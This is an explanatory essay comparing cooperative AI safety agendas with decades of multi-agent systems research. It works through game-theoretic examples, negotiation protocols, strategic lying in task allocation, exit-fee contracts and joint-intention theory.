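# Cooperative AI research and the older field of multi-agent systems

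## What the complaint says and who the two communities are

Multi-agent systems (MAS) is a field of computer science that studies autonomous programs that interact, cooperate or compete. Since the 1980s, its researchers have studied how programs can negotiate, share out tasks, form teams and follow common rules. Computational game theory, a closely related field, studies games, auctions and voting, with a focus on algorithms and how much computation they need. Cooperative AI, a much younger research programme named in 2020, studies how AI can help people and machines improve their joint welfare. Since about 2018, researchers worried about advanced AI have also published safety agendas, which list research problems arising from its risks. Several of those problems concern bargaining, conflict and commitment between AIs.

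The two fields overlap, and some multi-agent researchers complain that newcomers overlook their work. The strongest fair version of the complaint is that work on cooperation between advanced AIs treated some problems as new when multi-agent researchers had defined and partly solved them decades before. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, writes that by 2010 researchers had "already actively studied and partially solved" the problems of coordinating several AI actors. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, warn that newcomers will lose time if they revisit what the field has already addressed. Both papers criticise the builders of language-model agents, programs that use a large language model to choose and carry out actions, so a charge against the safety agendas needs separate evidence.

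### The field behind AAMAS

Multi-agent systems research began with the idea of a team of experts, each with separate knowledge, who together solve a problem too hard for any one of them. Wooldridge (2026), in *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, recalls that researchers first called this "cooperative distributed problem solving" and later widened the subject to everything that arises when several AI systems interact. The wider subject includes programs that act for different owners and may have different goals. A method that works within a team, where all members share one goal, can fail between rivals.

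By the mid-1990s the field had a standard definition of an agent. Botti cites the 1995 wording of Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, which defines an agent as a computing system that sits in an environment and acts there flexibly and autonomously to meet its design objectives. One of an agent's standard properties was social ability, the capacity to communicate, cooperate or compete with other agents. Researchers also wrote common languages so that agents from different developers could exchange requests and offers. One, KQML, came out of a US defence research effort that started around 1990, and the standards body FIPA began issuing its own specifications in 1996.

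The main conference of the multi-agent systems community is the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS). According to IFAAMAS, the non-profit foundation that sponsors it, three meetings merged to form AAMAS in 2002. They were AGENTS, a conference on autonomous agents; ICMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems; and ATAL, a workshop on agent theories, architectures and languages. People also call the community AAMAS.

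Endriss, Nowé and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems*, gathered recollections from several long-standing members of the field. Maria Gini remembers one group that built agents as complete systems and another, from distributed AI, that was more theoretical. The two groups joined forces in Bologna, and Gini thinks this saved the field from splitting into too many small conferences. She also says that the work on agent architectures produced few systems in real use. Michael Luck replies that companies did use agent technology, in trading for example, but often kept quiet about it for commercial reasons. Victor Lesser sees only limited progress in forty years towards a general theory of distributed control, and wonders whether researchers in one corner of AAMAS even know the important results of another. If researchers within the field miss each other's results, it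 is less surprising that outsiders miss them too, though this may do just as much harm.

The field is still large. IFAAMAS's *Welcome Message from the Chairs* (2026) reports 1,359 reviewed submissions and 338 accepted full papers for the main track of the 25th conference, which added a topic area for generative and agentic AI.

### The safety researchers

Safety researchers turned to cooperation because they feared destructive conflict between powerful AI systems. Clifton (2020) wrote the research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that tries to reduce the risk of suffering on a vast scale. The agenda concerns AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton uses "cooperation failures" for the ways parties with such technology could waste or destroy what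 they value, including war, coercion and long-running social dilemmas. A failed bargain might do more damage when the parties are more capable. Clifton also expects that machines may bargain differently from people, since a program might commit itself more firmly, rewrite itself or build a successor, and model its counterpart more closely.

This was a change of direction for people used to thinking about alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what its human principal intends. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, call alignment a "vertical" problem, because one party's wishes take priority, and cooperation a "horizontal" one, because several principals have preferences that count. Solving the vertical problem does not solve the horizontal one, because an AI that serves its owner perfectly can still enter a ruinous conflict with an AI that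 serves someone else just as well.

The two communities partly overlap. Dafoe and colleagues say that most of their group had a background in multi-agent research, and one of them, Kate Larson, helped run a track of AAMAS in 2026. They are therefore a poor example of outsiders who had never heard of the field, and any judgment of "the safety researchers" as a group has to account for this overlap.

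### Three versions of the complaint

The complaint that newcomers ignored multi-agent research may mean that they did not cite it, that they rediscovered its results, or that they did not use its methods. Each claim has to be checked separately, because an author can cite an old paper without using its method, or miss the paper and still prove something new.

Missing citations are the easiest part of the complaint to check, because reference lists are public. A reader can pick a problem from a newer paper, find the older work that defined it, and see whether the paper cites that work where it discusses the problem. A list of older work in a background paragraph counts for less, because readers can't tell which item to read for a given problem. The crudest version of the complaint, that the agendas cite nothing from the field, is false. Clifton lists multi-agent systems among the fields that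 have long studied cooperation, and Dafoe and colleagues review decades of its work. A missing citation can also be harmless, because political scientists and economists studied many of the same problems. An author who learned about commitment from James Fearon's 1995 article on the causes of war may understand the idea without having read a multi-agent paper on it.

Rediscovery is harder to show because it requires an older and a newer result with the same assumptions and the same conclusion, and newer authors who present theirs as new. Shared vocabulary proves little, since "negotiation" between programs that one company built for a joint task is a different problem from negotiation between programs with rival owners. *Collaboration-by-Design versus Emergent Collaboration*, an online post about coordination and safe AI, makes this objection to the older literature. Its author knows the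 Contract Net, a 1980 protocol through which programs contract tasks out to one another, but finds that most work in this line assumes agents whose designers meant them to cooperate. Getting cooperation from agents not designed for it would then be a separate and largely open problem.

The objection has merit but is too broad. The post's author calls the literature review behind it quick and invites correction. As Dafoe and colleagues note, Sarit Kraus argued in 1997 that the field should study parties whose interests partly conflict. Botti describes negotiation and auctions among self-interested agents as established subjects. To determine how much of the newer work the older work covers, one would have to compare their assumptions result by result.

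To support the complaint about ignored methods, a critic has to show that an older tool would have done the job better. Its absence from a new system is not enough. For example, most language-model agents write to each other in ordinary English, and Botti, like La Malfa and colleagues, recommends reconsidering structured languages such as KQML. A fair trial would give the same agents the same task, once in English and once in a structured language, and compare errors and cost. The older tools might do worse in some of these trials. Botti grants that a language model can break down an arbitrary instruction, which an older agent with a fixed library of plans could not do.

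The versions of the complaint also suit its two targets differently. Safety agendas describe problems and seldom involve building anything, so the evidence about them is mainly their citations and the problems they list as unsolved. Builders of language-model agents publish working software, so critics can compare methods directly.

### The game theory behind the dispute

Both communities describe these situations as games. A game specifies the players, the choices open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of choices. A higher payoff means an outcome the player prefers. A two-player game can be written as a table. In the tables below, which use Clifton's numbers, one player picks a row and the other picks a column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

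The Prisoner's Dilemma is named after a story about two prisoners whom a jailer invites to confess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, each is better off confessing whatever the other does, but if both confess, they end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. Staying silent is called cooperating with the other prisoner, and confessing is called defecting.

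| Prisoner's Dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each can yield by swerving or dare by driving on.

| Chicken | Other yields | Other dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Dare** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In symbols, if player i plays s*ᵢ and the others play s*₋ᵢ, then uᵢ(s*ᵢ, s*₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s*₋ᵢ) for every alternative sᵢ, where uᵢ is that player's payoff. The Prisoner's Dilemma has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both players defect and get −2 each, because defecting raises a player's payoff from −1 to 0 against a cooperator and from −3 to −2 against a defector.

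Chicken has two equilibria in which one driver dares and the other yields. The darer would drop from 1 to 0 by yielding, and the yielder from −1 to −10 by daring. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other yields, and if both act on that preference, they crash. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random. Suppose the other driver dares with probability q. Yielding then has an average payoff of −q, and daring has an average payoff of (1 − q) − 10q = 1 − 11q. These are equal when q = 1/10, so each driver dares one time in ten, they crash one time in a hundred, and each has an average payoff of −0.1.

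A worse crash does not by itself make this third equilibrium worse. If each driver loses K in a crash, the same calculation gives q = 1/K and an expected payoff of −1/K. With K at 1,000, the drivers dare so rarely that each expects to lose only 1/1,000. The reason to fear catastrophe is therefore that players may fail to reach an equilibrium together, or may commit irreversibly to daring.

Clifton also borrows a distinction between greed and fear from the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache. Greed is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and fear is what a player saves by defecting against a defector. In the Prisoner's Dilemma both equal 1. In Chicken greed is again 1, but fear is −10 − (−1) = −9, because the worst outcome for a driver is when both dare. A player who becomes sure that the other will defect should also defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma but should give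 way in Chicken, which is why threats work in Chicken.

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement because both players go from −2 to −1. In Chicken, the three other outcomes are all Pareto improvements on the crash, but none of them is a Pareto improvement on another. The two drivers can therefore agree that they must not crash and still disagree about which of the other outcomes they want.

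Clifton takes an example with the same structure from the political scientist Robert Powell. Two countries dispute a territory worth d to each. The first would win a war with probability p, and war would cost each side c. Fighting gives them pd − c and (1 − p)d − c on average. If they agree on p, they can instead hold a lottery with those odds and expect pd and (1 − p)d. With a territory worth 10, a 60 per cent chance of victory for the first country and a cost of 2, the expected payoffs are 4 and 2 from fighting and 6 and 4 from the lottery.

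Both games are mixed-motive games, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Such games fall between those of pure common interest, such as a team task with a shared score, and those of pure conflict, such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss and the two cannot both gain by cooperating. Pure conflict is rare. Dafoe and colleagues point to a catalogue of the 144 distinct games that two players with two choices each can face, when games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the outcomes. The overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

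How much the older field worked on this middle ground bears directly on the complaint. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), most multi-agent work, especially on learning, dealt until recently with either pure cooperation or pure competition. A citation count by Dafoe and colleagues, based on a rough keyword sort, suggests that machine learning focused more on pure conflict. Work on pure conflict received about 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning papers, against 4 per cent in other multi-agent papers. The count does not show how many of the remaining citations went to work on teams with a single goal.

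A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others have reason to believe will be carried out. Powell's lottery needs a credible commitment to accept the result, because the country that loses the draw can still send in its army. Fearon counted the lack of credible commitment among the main reasons rational parties go to war, along with private information that each side has reason to misrepresent.

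Commitment can also do harm. A driver in Chicken who visibly throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver should, because swerving yields −1 and crashing yields −10. Both drivers have reason to do this first, and if both do it at once, they crash. The threat works only if the other driver sees it, so greater openness between the parties can make such threats easier to carry out as well as easier to detect in time.

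In the Prisoner's Dilemma, commitment helps both players. A bare promise to cooperate is worthless, because defecting still gives a higher payoff when the other player believes the promise. But if both players sign a contract under which any defector pays a fine of 2, defecting against a cooperator yields −2 while cooperating yields −1, and defecting against a defector yields −4 while cooperating yields −3. With any fine above 1, each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. The contract works only if somebody can detect a defection and collect the fine.

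## Negotiation and breakable contracts between programs, 1980 to 2010

Programs that work together need a way to assign tasks. Reid Smith, a researcher at a Canadian defence laboratory, borrowed one from business, where a client invites bids and picks a winner. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) set out the messages that computers in a network could use to assign tasks through bids.

A computer that has a task to give away becomes the task's manager. It broadcasts an announcement with a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain and a deadline. Each idle computer compares the announcements it receives and bids on the task that suits it best. The manager awards the task to the best bidder, which becomes the contractor. A contractor can also split its task and announce the parts, which makes it the manager of those parts. Because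 any computer can take either role, the network has no central controller whose failure would stop all work. If a contractor breaks down, its manager can announce the task again.

Smith tried the protocol in a simulated network of sensors that mapped vehicle traffic over a wide area. The managers had processing power but no sensors, and they needed sensors of several types, well spread over their area. The sensor stations had little processing power. Each station compared the announcements it received and sent its bid to the nearest manager, because distance made communication harder. It did so just before that manager's deadline. The managers then chose a set of bidders that covered their area. Smith used "negotiation" to mean this mutual choice, in which each side applied its own criterion and neither bargained over price.

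The computers in a contract net share a language and work on one overall problem. Bids are binding, so a computer that wins several tasks at once has to queue them, but a manager can cancel a contract at any time by sending a termination message. *Collaboration-by-Design versus Emergent Collaboration* objected that the older literature assumes agents whose designers meant them to cooperate. This objection applies to the Contract Net but not to later research on programs with different owners.

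### Deals between programs with different owners

Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin gave that research much of its vocabulary in their 1994 book *Rules of Encounter*. Their paper *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) develops the theory for one class of problems. They point out that a designer who controls every program can build in whatever behaviour helps the whole system. Nobody has that control when AT&T's computers negotiate with MCI's over telephone traffic, so the most anyone can do is choose rules under which selfish programs will behave well.

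Zlotkin and Rosenschein imagine engineers from rival companies meeting to choose those rules. The engineers learn the properties of each protocol, such as whether it avoids waste and whether a program can gain by cheating. They agree on one, then build their programs separately. Since no company can inspect or dictate another's program, the recommended strategy has to be a Nash equilibrium.

In the simplest class of problems, called task-oriented domains, each agent has a set of tasks it could do alone. The cost to one agent of doing a set of tasks X is c(X). Adding tasks never lowers the cost, and the cost of doing no tasks is zero. In the main example, two postmen start from the same post office, and c(X) is the length of the shortest round trip that visits every address in X.

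Suppose the agents start with task sets T₁ and T₂. A deal is a new division of the work, D₁ and D₂, that still covers every task. Agent k's utility from the deal is the cost it saves:

Uₖ = c(Tₖ) − c(Dₖ)

If the talks fail, each agent does its original tasks and has a utility of 0, an outcome called the conflict deal. For example, suppose both postmen have letters for the same two addresses, 3 km from the office in opposite directions. Without a deal, each would walk 12 km. If each takes one address, each walks 6 km and has a utility of 6.

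The deals worth discussing, called the negotiation set, are the Pareto optimal deals that give neither agent less than the conflict deal. A deal is Pareto optimal if no other deal is better for one agent and at least as good for the other. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that the negotiation set is never empty in a task-oriented domain. Usually it contains several deals, and the agents disagree about which is best.

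Since a task cannot be split, the agents may also draw lots. In an all-or-nothing deal, one agent does all the tasks with probability p, and otherwise the other does them all. By adjusting p, they can divide the work saved as finely as they like, provided that both care only about how much work they do on average.

### Concession and the Nash bargaining solution

Rosenschein and Zlotkin used the monotonic concession protocol, which imitates ordinary haggling, to pick one deal from the negotiation set. *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) describes its steps. Both agents start by making an offer at the same time. In every later round, each agent either repeats its offer or makes a new one that is better for the other agent. They agree as soon as either agent would do at least as well under the other's offer as under its own. If both repeat their offers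 in the same round, the negotiation fails. The process always ends because the number of possible deals is finite and neither agent can take back a concession.

The protocol does not determine who should concede. For that, Rosenschein and Zlotkin turned to a rule from the economist Frederik Zeuthen, which compares how willing the two agents are to risk a breakdown. If the conflict deal is worth 0, agent i's risk is:

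Riskᵢ = (utility to i of its own offer − utility to i of the other's offer) ÷ utility to i of its own offer

The numerator is what the agent loses by giving in, and the denominator is what it loses if the talks fail. When the ratio is close to 1, giving in is almost as bad as failure, so the agent has little more to lose and holds out. The agent with the lower risk concedes enough that the other must make the next concession. If the risks are equal, both concede.

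The game theorist John Harsanyi later gave a reason for using this ratio. Suppose agent 1 expects the other agent to refuse its offer with probability p. Holding out is then worth, on average, (1 − p) times the value of its own offer, while giving in guarantees it the value of the other's offer. Holding out is better as long as p is below agent 1's risk, so the ratio is the highest chance of breakdown that an agent should accept to hold out for its own offer.

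Three possible deals are enough to show the rule at work.

| Deal | Utility to agent 1 | Utility to agent 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 42 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 27 |

Agent 1 first offers A, and agent 2 offers C. Agent 1's risk is (10 − 3)/10 = 0.70, and agent 2's is (9 − 2)/9 = 0.78. Agent 1 has the lower risk, so it concedes and offers B. Its risk is now (7 − 3)/7 = 0.57, while agent 2's is (9 − 6)/9 = 0.33. Agent 2 now has the lower risk, so it concedes and accepts B.

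B also has the highest product of utilities. If agents 1 and 2 currently offer x₁ and x₂, agent 1's risk is no higher than agent 2's when 1 − u₁(x₂)/u₁(x₁) ≤ 1 − u₂(x₁)/u₂(x₂), which rearranges to u₁(x₁)u₂(x₁) ≤ u₁(x₂)u₂(x₂). So in each round the agent whose offer has the lower product concedes, and the agents end at a deal with the highest product.

That deal is the Nash bargaining solution. If d₁ and d₂ are the payoffs without an agreement, it is the deal that maximises (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂) among those that leave neither party worse off than no agreement. John Nash proved that this is the only rule that meets five conditions for a fair settlement. Neither party gets less than it would without a deal, no available gain is wasted, and parties in identical positions get the same. The result also stays the same if deals the parties would not have chosen are removed, or if one party's utility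 is measured in different units.

The condition about units rules out maximising the sum instead of the product. If agent 2 multiplies all its utilities by ten, every product in the table grows tenfold and B still has the highest. The sums become 30, 67 and 93, so a rule that maximised the sum would switch from B to C. Nash's proof also requires a continuous range of possible deals. Indivisible tasks do not provide one, so Zlotkin and Rosenschein use the product as a reasonable standard and do not claim that the proof carries over. When agents can draw lots and combining tasks never raises the total cost, maximising the product splits the total saving S equally between the two agents, because S is fixed and U₁(S − U₁) is highest when U₁ = S/2.

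Much of this came from economics. Endriss (2006) writes in the lecture slides *Bilateral Negotiation* that Rosenschein and Zlotkin coined the terms "monotonic concession protocol" and "Zeuthen strategy", but that the basic ideas had been around since the 1950s. An author who cites only Nash for the bargaining solution is therefore citing the original source. The multi-agent researchers added a protocol that programs could run and studied when it works.

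The combination has a flaw in its last step. Suppose two deals remain, worth (3, 1) and (1, 3), and each agent is offering the one it prefers. Their risks are equal, at 2/3, so under Zeuthen's rule both should concede. If both do, a coin toss decides, and each expects 2. An agent that stands firm while the other concedes gets 3, but if both stand firm they get nothing, so this is a game of Chicken. In the equilibrium in which both choose at random, each stands firm half the time, the talks fail one time in four, and each expects only 1.5. Endriss therefore describes Zeuthen's rule as almost stable, and notes that fixing the last step by having agents choose at random gives up efficiency.

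A simpler protocol avoids the problem by having each agent make a single offer and choosing the offer with the higher product. Each agent's best strategy is then to propose the deal it prefers among those with the highest product. Endriss still studies step-by-step concession because it resembles the way people negotiate.

In *Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining*, Dias and Vetschera (2019) criticize Zeuthen's reasoning for treating the two sides differently. The party doing the calculation can accept or make a counteroffer but cannot quit, while it assumes its opponent can accept or quit but cannot counter.

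With more than two agents, it is no longer clear what counts as a concession. Endriss compares seven definitions, including an offer that is better for every other agent, better for at least one, or better for the worst-off. If an offer only has to be better for one other agent, an agent can alternate between two offers forever and each switch will count as a concession. Restricting agents to two-party deals does not solve the problem, because it can rule out deals that benefit everyone. For example, three agents might sit in a circle, each holding its second-favourite of three items while its left-hand neighbour holds its favourite. Any swap between two of them leaves one with its least favourite item, but if all three pass their items to the right, each gets its favourite.

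### When lying about one's tasks pays

The example so far assumes that each postman knows the other's letters. In practice, agents may have to declare their tasks, and they can lie. Zlotkin and Rosenschein distinguish three kinds of lie. An agent can hide a real task, claim a phantom task that it could not produce if asked, or claim a decoy task that it could fabricate on demand.

In their phantom example, two postmen, agents 1 and 2, have letters for the same two addresses. Whoever takes the nearer address saves 4 units of travel, and whoever takes the farther one saves 2. If both are honest, they choose at random, so each expects to save 3. Suppose agent 1 falsely claims to have another letter for a remote address beyond the nearer one. Agent 2 would lose by going that far, so agent 1 gets that route, which passes the nearer address. Agent 1 then goes only to the nearer address and is certain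 to save 4. Agent 2 saves 2 and cannot check whether the remote letter existed. The total saving is still 6, so this lie only shifts 1 unit of expected saving from agent 2 to agent 1.

A decoy can also reduce the total saving. In another example, agent 1's own round costs 6, agent 2's costs 4, and a single round for all the letters costs 7. Cooperation saves 3, so honest agents who draw lots for the whole job expect to save 1.5 each. Agent 1 then invents a letter for an address that lies on its own route but off the joint one, so the joint job appears to cost 9 and save only 1. To split this apparent saving equally, the agents set agent 1's chance of doing the job at 11/18, instead of the 9/14 they would have chosen if both were honest. If agent 1 is chosen, it skips the invented address and travels only 7, so it expects to save 6 − 7 × 11/18 = 1.72. If agent 2 is chosen, it travels the full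 9, so it expects to save only 0.5, and the total expected saving falls from 3 to 2.22.

An agent can exploit this without knowing the other's addresses. If it knows that its own tasks take more work than the other's, it can create a decoy that may help it and never hurts it.

Whether such lies benefit the agent that tells them depends on how costs combine. Zlotkin and Rosenschein define three nested classes of domains, of which the modular domains are the narrowest. The table shows which lies can be beneficial when the agents use all-or-nothing deals.

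| Class | Condition on costs | Example | Lies that can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | c(X ∪ Y) = c(X) + c(Y) − c(X ∩ Y) | Sending faxes, where each connection has its own price | None |
| Concave | Adding work to a larger set never costs more than adding it to a smaller set within it | Queries to a shared database | None |
| Subadditive | c(X ∪ Y) ≤ c(X) + c(Y) | Delivering letters on any map | Decoys, and phantoms if nobody punishes a discovered lie |

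Other kinds of deal give less protection. If the agents may draw lots over arbitrary divisions of the work, an agent can gain by hiding a letter even in a modular domain, in one case raising its expected saving from 4 to 4.5. Restricting the agents to all-or-nothing deals does not reduce their average saving, because in every subadditive domain one of those deals achieves the highest Nash product. The engineers at the imagined meeting therefore learn that this restriction removes the reason to lie.

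### Bargaining against the clock

Negotiation takes time, and critics worried that the time programs spent negotiating would cancel out their gains. In *The Function of Time in Cooperative Negotiations* (1991), the computer scientist Sarit Kraus and the political scientist Jonathan Wilkenfeld included the losses from delay in their model. Their example is two agents who must paint a wall. One has the paint and the other the brush, so neither can do the job alone, and each wants to do as little of it as possible.

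The agents take turns proposing how to divide the work. The other agent either accepts, or refuses and makes the next proposal. If they agree in period t that agent i will do a share sᵢ of the painting, agent i's utility is δᵢᵗ(1 − sᵢ), where δᵢ is between 0 and 1. A patient agent has a δ close to 1, so delay reduces its utility only slightly.

The model builds on a 1982 result by the economist Ariel Rubinstein. If both agents behave rationally at every stage, there is one equilibrium, in which they agree immediately. The first proposer works out the largest share of the work that the other agent would accept rather than wait, and offers exactly that. If both agents have the same discount factor δ, the first proposer does δ/(1 + δ) of the work. For δ = 0.9, that is 47 per cent, which leaves the other with 53 per cent. The other agent gets a utility of 0.47 if it accepts. If it refuses and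 becomes the proposer, it can get 0.53 one period later, but discounting reduces that to 0.47, so it gains nothing by waiting.

Patience often matters more than moving first. Under the formula, a patient agent (δ = 0.9) that makes the first proposal to a less patient one (δ = 0.8) does 29 per cent of the work. If the less patient agent proposes first, the patient one still does only 36 per cent.

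Kraus and Wilkenfeld then allow an agent to leave the negotiation, for instance to cover the wall with wallpaper instead. The option to leave can change the terms even if no agent uses it. Under their conditions, the agents still agree in the first period. They can also do so when one side gains from delay, for example by using a shared resource during the talks, as long as the other side can leave. With Zlotkin, they developed the model for sharing resources and distributing tasks in *Multiagent negotiation under time constraints* (1995). Kraus, Wilkenfeld and their colleagues (2008) later built an automated negotiator for crises, which they define as urgent conflicts that threaten core values and in which either side may opt out. The field had therefore expanded from cooperative sensors to situations close to those that the safety agendas would describe.

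However, the prediction of immediate agreement depends on the strong assumptions that each agent knows the other's preferences and that something forces both to carry out whatever they agree to.

### Contracts with a price for leaving

A binding agreement can turn out badly when circumstances change. Smith's managers could cancel a contract without paying anything, because the contractor had no interests of its own. A contractor with a different owner would need to be compensated. In 1996, Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed levelled commitment contracts, in which each party may leave at any time by paying a fee fixed in advance. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) gives the full analysis. A fee of zero means no commitment, a prohibitive fee means full commitment, and the parties can choose any level in between.

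The usual alternative was a contingency contract, which states in advance what each party owes in every possible situation. Sandholm and Lesser object that the parties may not foresee every event and that the number of combinations of events grows very quickly. Some events are also visible to only one party, which can then lie about them. With an exit fee, each party decides whether to leave based on what it knows, and nobody has to verify its reason.

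It is not obvious that such an option helps both sides, because extra information can leave every player in a game worse off. Sandholm and Lesser give the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Players who can tell the two actions apart both defect, for a total of 2. If they could not tell them apart and chose at random, their expected total would be 4.5. Exit fees can also lead a party that wants to leave to stay, in the hope that the other will leave first and pay the fee.

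Their main example shows that the option can still be worthwhile. A buyer needs a task done, and a supplier can take on one task. Each will later receive an outside offer. The buyer's is equally likely to be any price from 0 to 100, with an average of 50, and the supplier's any price from 0 to 110, with an average of 55. The buyer will not commit to paying more than 50, and the supplier will not commit to accepting less than 55, so no binding price suits both.

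Suppose they sign at a price of 52.5, with an exit fee of 30 for the buyer and 20 for the supplier. The supplier decides first whether to stay. If it stays, the buyer will leave when its outside price plus the fee of 30 is below 52.5. That requires an outside price below 22.5, which has a 22.5 per cent chance.

The supplier takes this into account. If its outside offer is b, leaving gives it b − 20. Staying gives it an average of 0.225 × (b + 30) + 0.775 × 52.5, because the buyer may release it and pay the fee. Leaving is better only when b is above 87.0. If the supplier had no chance of collecting the buyer's fee, it would leave at any offer above 72.5. Waiting for the other side to pay therefore keeps the pair in some contracts that they should end, but both still do better on average than without the contract.

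| Arrangement | Buyer | Supplier | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | −50 | 55 | 5 |
| Binding contract at 52.5 | −52.5 | 52.5 | 0 |
| Contract with exit fees | −45.8 | 61.7 | 15.9 |

The option to leave raises the joint total by 10.9 compared with no contract. Prices and fees paid between the buyer and supplier cancel out in the total, so keeping the contract is worth 0 to the pair, and parting is worth the supplier's outside offer minus the buyer's outside price. The pair should part only when that difference is positive. If a perfectly informed referee applied this test every time, the pair would average 20.2, so the exit fees achieve most of the possible gain.

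Sandholm and Lesser prove a more general result. If outside offers have known limits and there is some chance that the buyer's outside price will be lower than the supplier's average outside offer, then for every binding contract there is a contract with exit fees that both parties prefer. They find similar gains when the parties decide at the same time whether to leave. The model assumes that both parties know the probabilities of the outside offers and that somebody can collect the fee, as with the fine in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

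### The negotiation competition and the limits of the models

In 2010 researchers started the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, held alongside that year's AAMAS. Teams entered programs that bargained in pairs over several issues, alternating offers against a deadline. Each program was given its own utility for every possible agreement but not its opponent's, so it had to infer its opponent's utilities from the offers it received. Zeuthen's rule can't be applied directly in this setting, because comparing the two sides' risks requires both sides' utilities.

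Researchers had already begun to relax the assumption of known utilities. In *An agenda-based framework for multi-issue negotiation*, Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2004) modelled bargaining over several issues under time pressure and with incomplete information, and let the order in which the agents settle the issues emerge from the bargaining. But a program in these models still has exact numbers for its own preferences, and the competition's organisers supplied the protocol and the list of issues. Language-model negotiators can bargain in ordinary English over any issue that comes up, often without exact numbers for their preferences or a protocol and list of issues supplied in advance.

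The need for an agreed protocol is harder to remove. Zlotkin and Rosenschein accept that a set of rules may have several equilibria, some of them bad, because they openly rely on the engineers meeting to choose a good one together. Telephone companies that want to share lines have good reason to hold such a meeting, but developers or governments that distrust each other may not. Each side's program may then play its part in a different equilibrium, as when each driver in Chicken expects the other to swerve.

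Task-oriented domains are also unusual in that failing to agree leaves no agent worse off than if the others did not exist, since each postman can still deliver its own letters. Zlotkin and Rosenschein treat conflicts over resources as a separate class of problems, and warn that a protocol suited to one class may fail in another. Even if the only change is that the postmen need not return to the office, the results for subadditive domains no longer apply, because two addresses that each take 1 unit of travel to reach can together take 3.

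Threats change the bargaining result. Suppose that in the example with deals A, B and C, agent 1 can credibly threaten to lower agent 2's payoff by ten units if negotiation breaks down, without lowering its own. The payoffs without agreement are now 0 and −10. The Nash products become 10 × 12 = 120 for A, 7 × 16 = 112 for B and 3 × 19 = 57 for C. The solution moves from B to A, and agent 2's utility falls from 6 to 2 although agent 1 never carries out the threat. The postmen cannot make such threats, because in a task-oriented domain neither agent can stop the other from doing its own tasks at the usual cost.

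## Teamwork, social laws and mechanism design, 1990 to 2010

Two programs that have agreed to work together can still fail if one of them learns something the other doesn't know. In the 1990s, several research groups tried to specify what partners owe each other after they agree. Others looked for ways to avoid most negotiation, by fixing rules in advance or by choosing payments that make honesty worthwhile.

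### Joint intentions

In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) contrast ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic coordinate by following signs and rules but have no common goal. In the simplest convoy, driver A leads driver B until B knows the route home. Suppose each driver intends to play their part as long as the other does, and each knows that the other intends this. If A then realises that A doesn't know where B lives, nothing stops A from speeding away. If B recognises the road, B can pull over to enjoy the scenery without telling A.

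Considerate drivers can lose each other too. When A makes a turn, B may wrongly conclude that A is lost and make other plans. When B stops because of car trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. B may even hesitate to stop, fearing that A would misunderstand why.

Levesque and colleagues therefore define a joint commitment in terms of mutual belief. A group mutually believes something if every member believes it, every member believes that the others believe it, and so on without end. The members are jointly committed to a goal p under three conditions:

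- They mutually believe that p is not true yet.
- They mutually believe that each of them wants p to become true.
- They mutually believe that each holds p as a "weak goal", and this lasts until they mutually believe that p is true, that it can never be true, or that their reason for wanting it has gone.

A member has a weak goal if it still wants p, or if it has privately discovered that p is achieved or impossible and wants everyone to know. A member who discovers this stops pursuing p, and the joint commitment ends at that moment, but the duty to tell the others lasts until all of them know. In the convoy, B must signal when it recognises the road, and A must assume that B is still following until A sees a signal.

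A member also has to keep working when it only suspects that its partner has given up. This can waste effort, but Levesque and colleagues compare the alternative to the Prisoner's Dilemma. If each member quit at the first doubt, the project would collapse and both would lose. A member who persists can at least count on its partner to tell it if the work becomes pointless. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, describe this as a trade in which members accept some overhead in return for sharing the load in a way that survives certain failures and misunderstandings.

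The same reasoning applies to contracts and treaties. Each party to a contract must show the other that it has done its part, which is why contracts usually name concrete deliverables. Levesque and colleagues are pessimistic about treaties between adversaries. If either side suspects the other, or believes the other suspects it, they have no mutual belief in a common goal and therefore no joint commitment. The definition specifies what trust would consist of, but not how adversaries could establish it.

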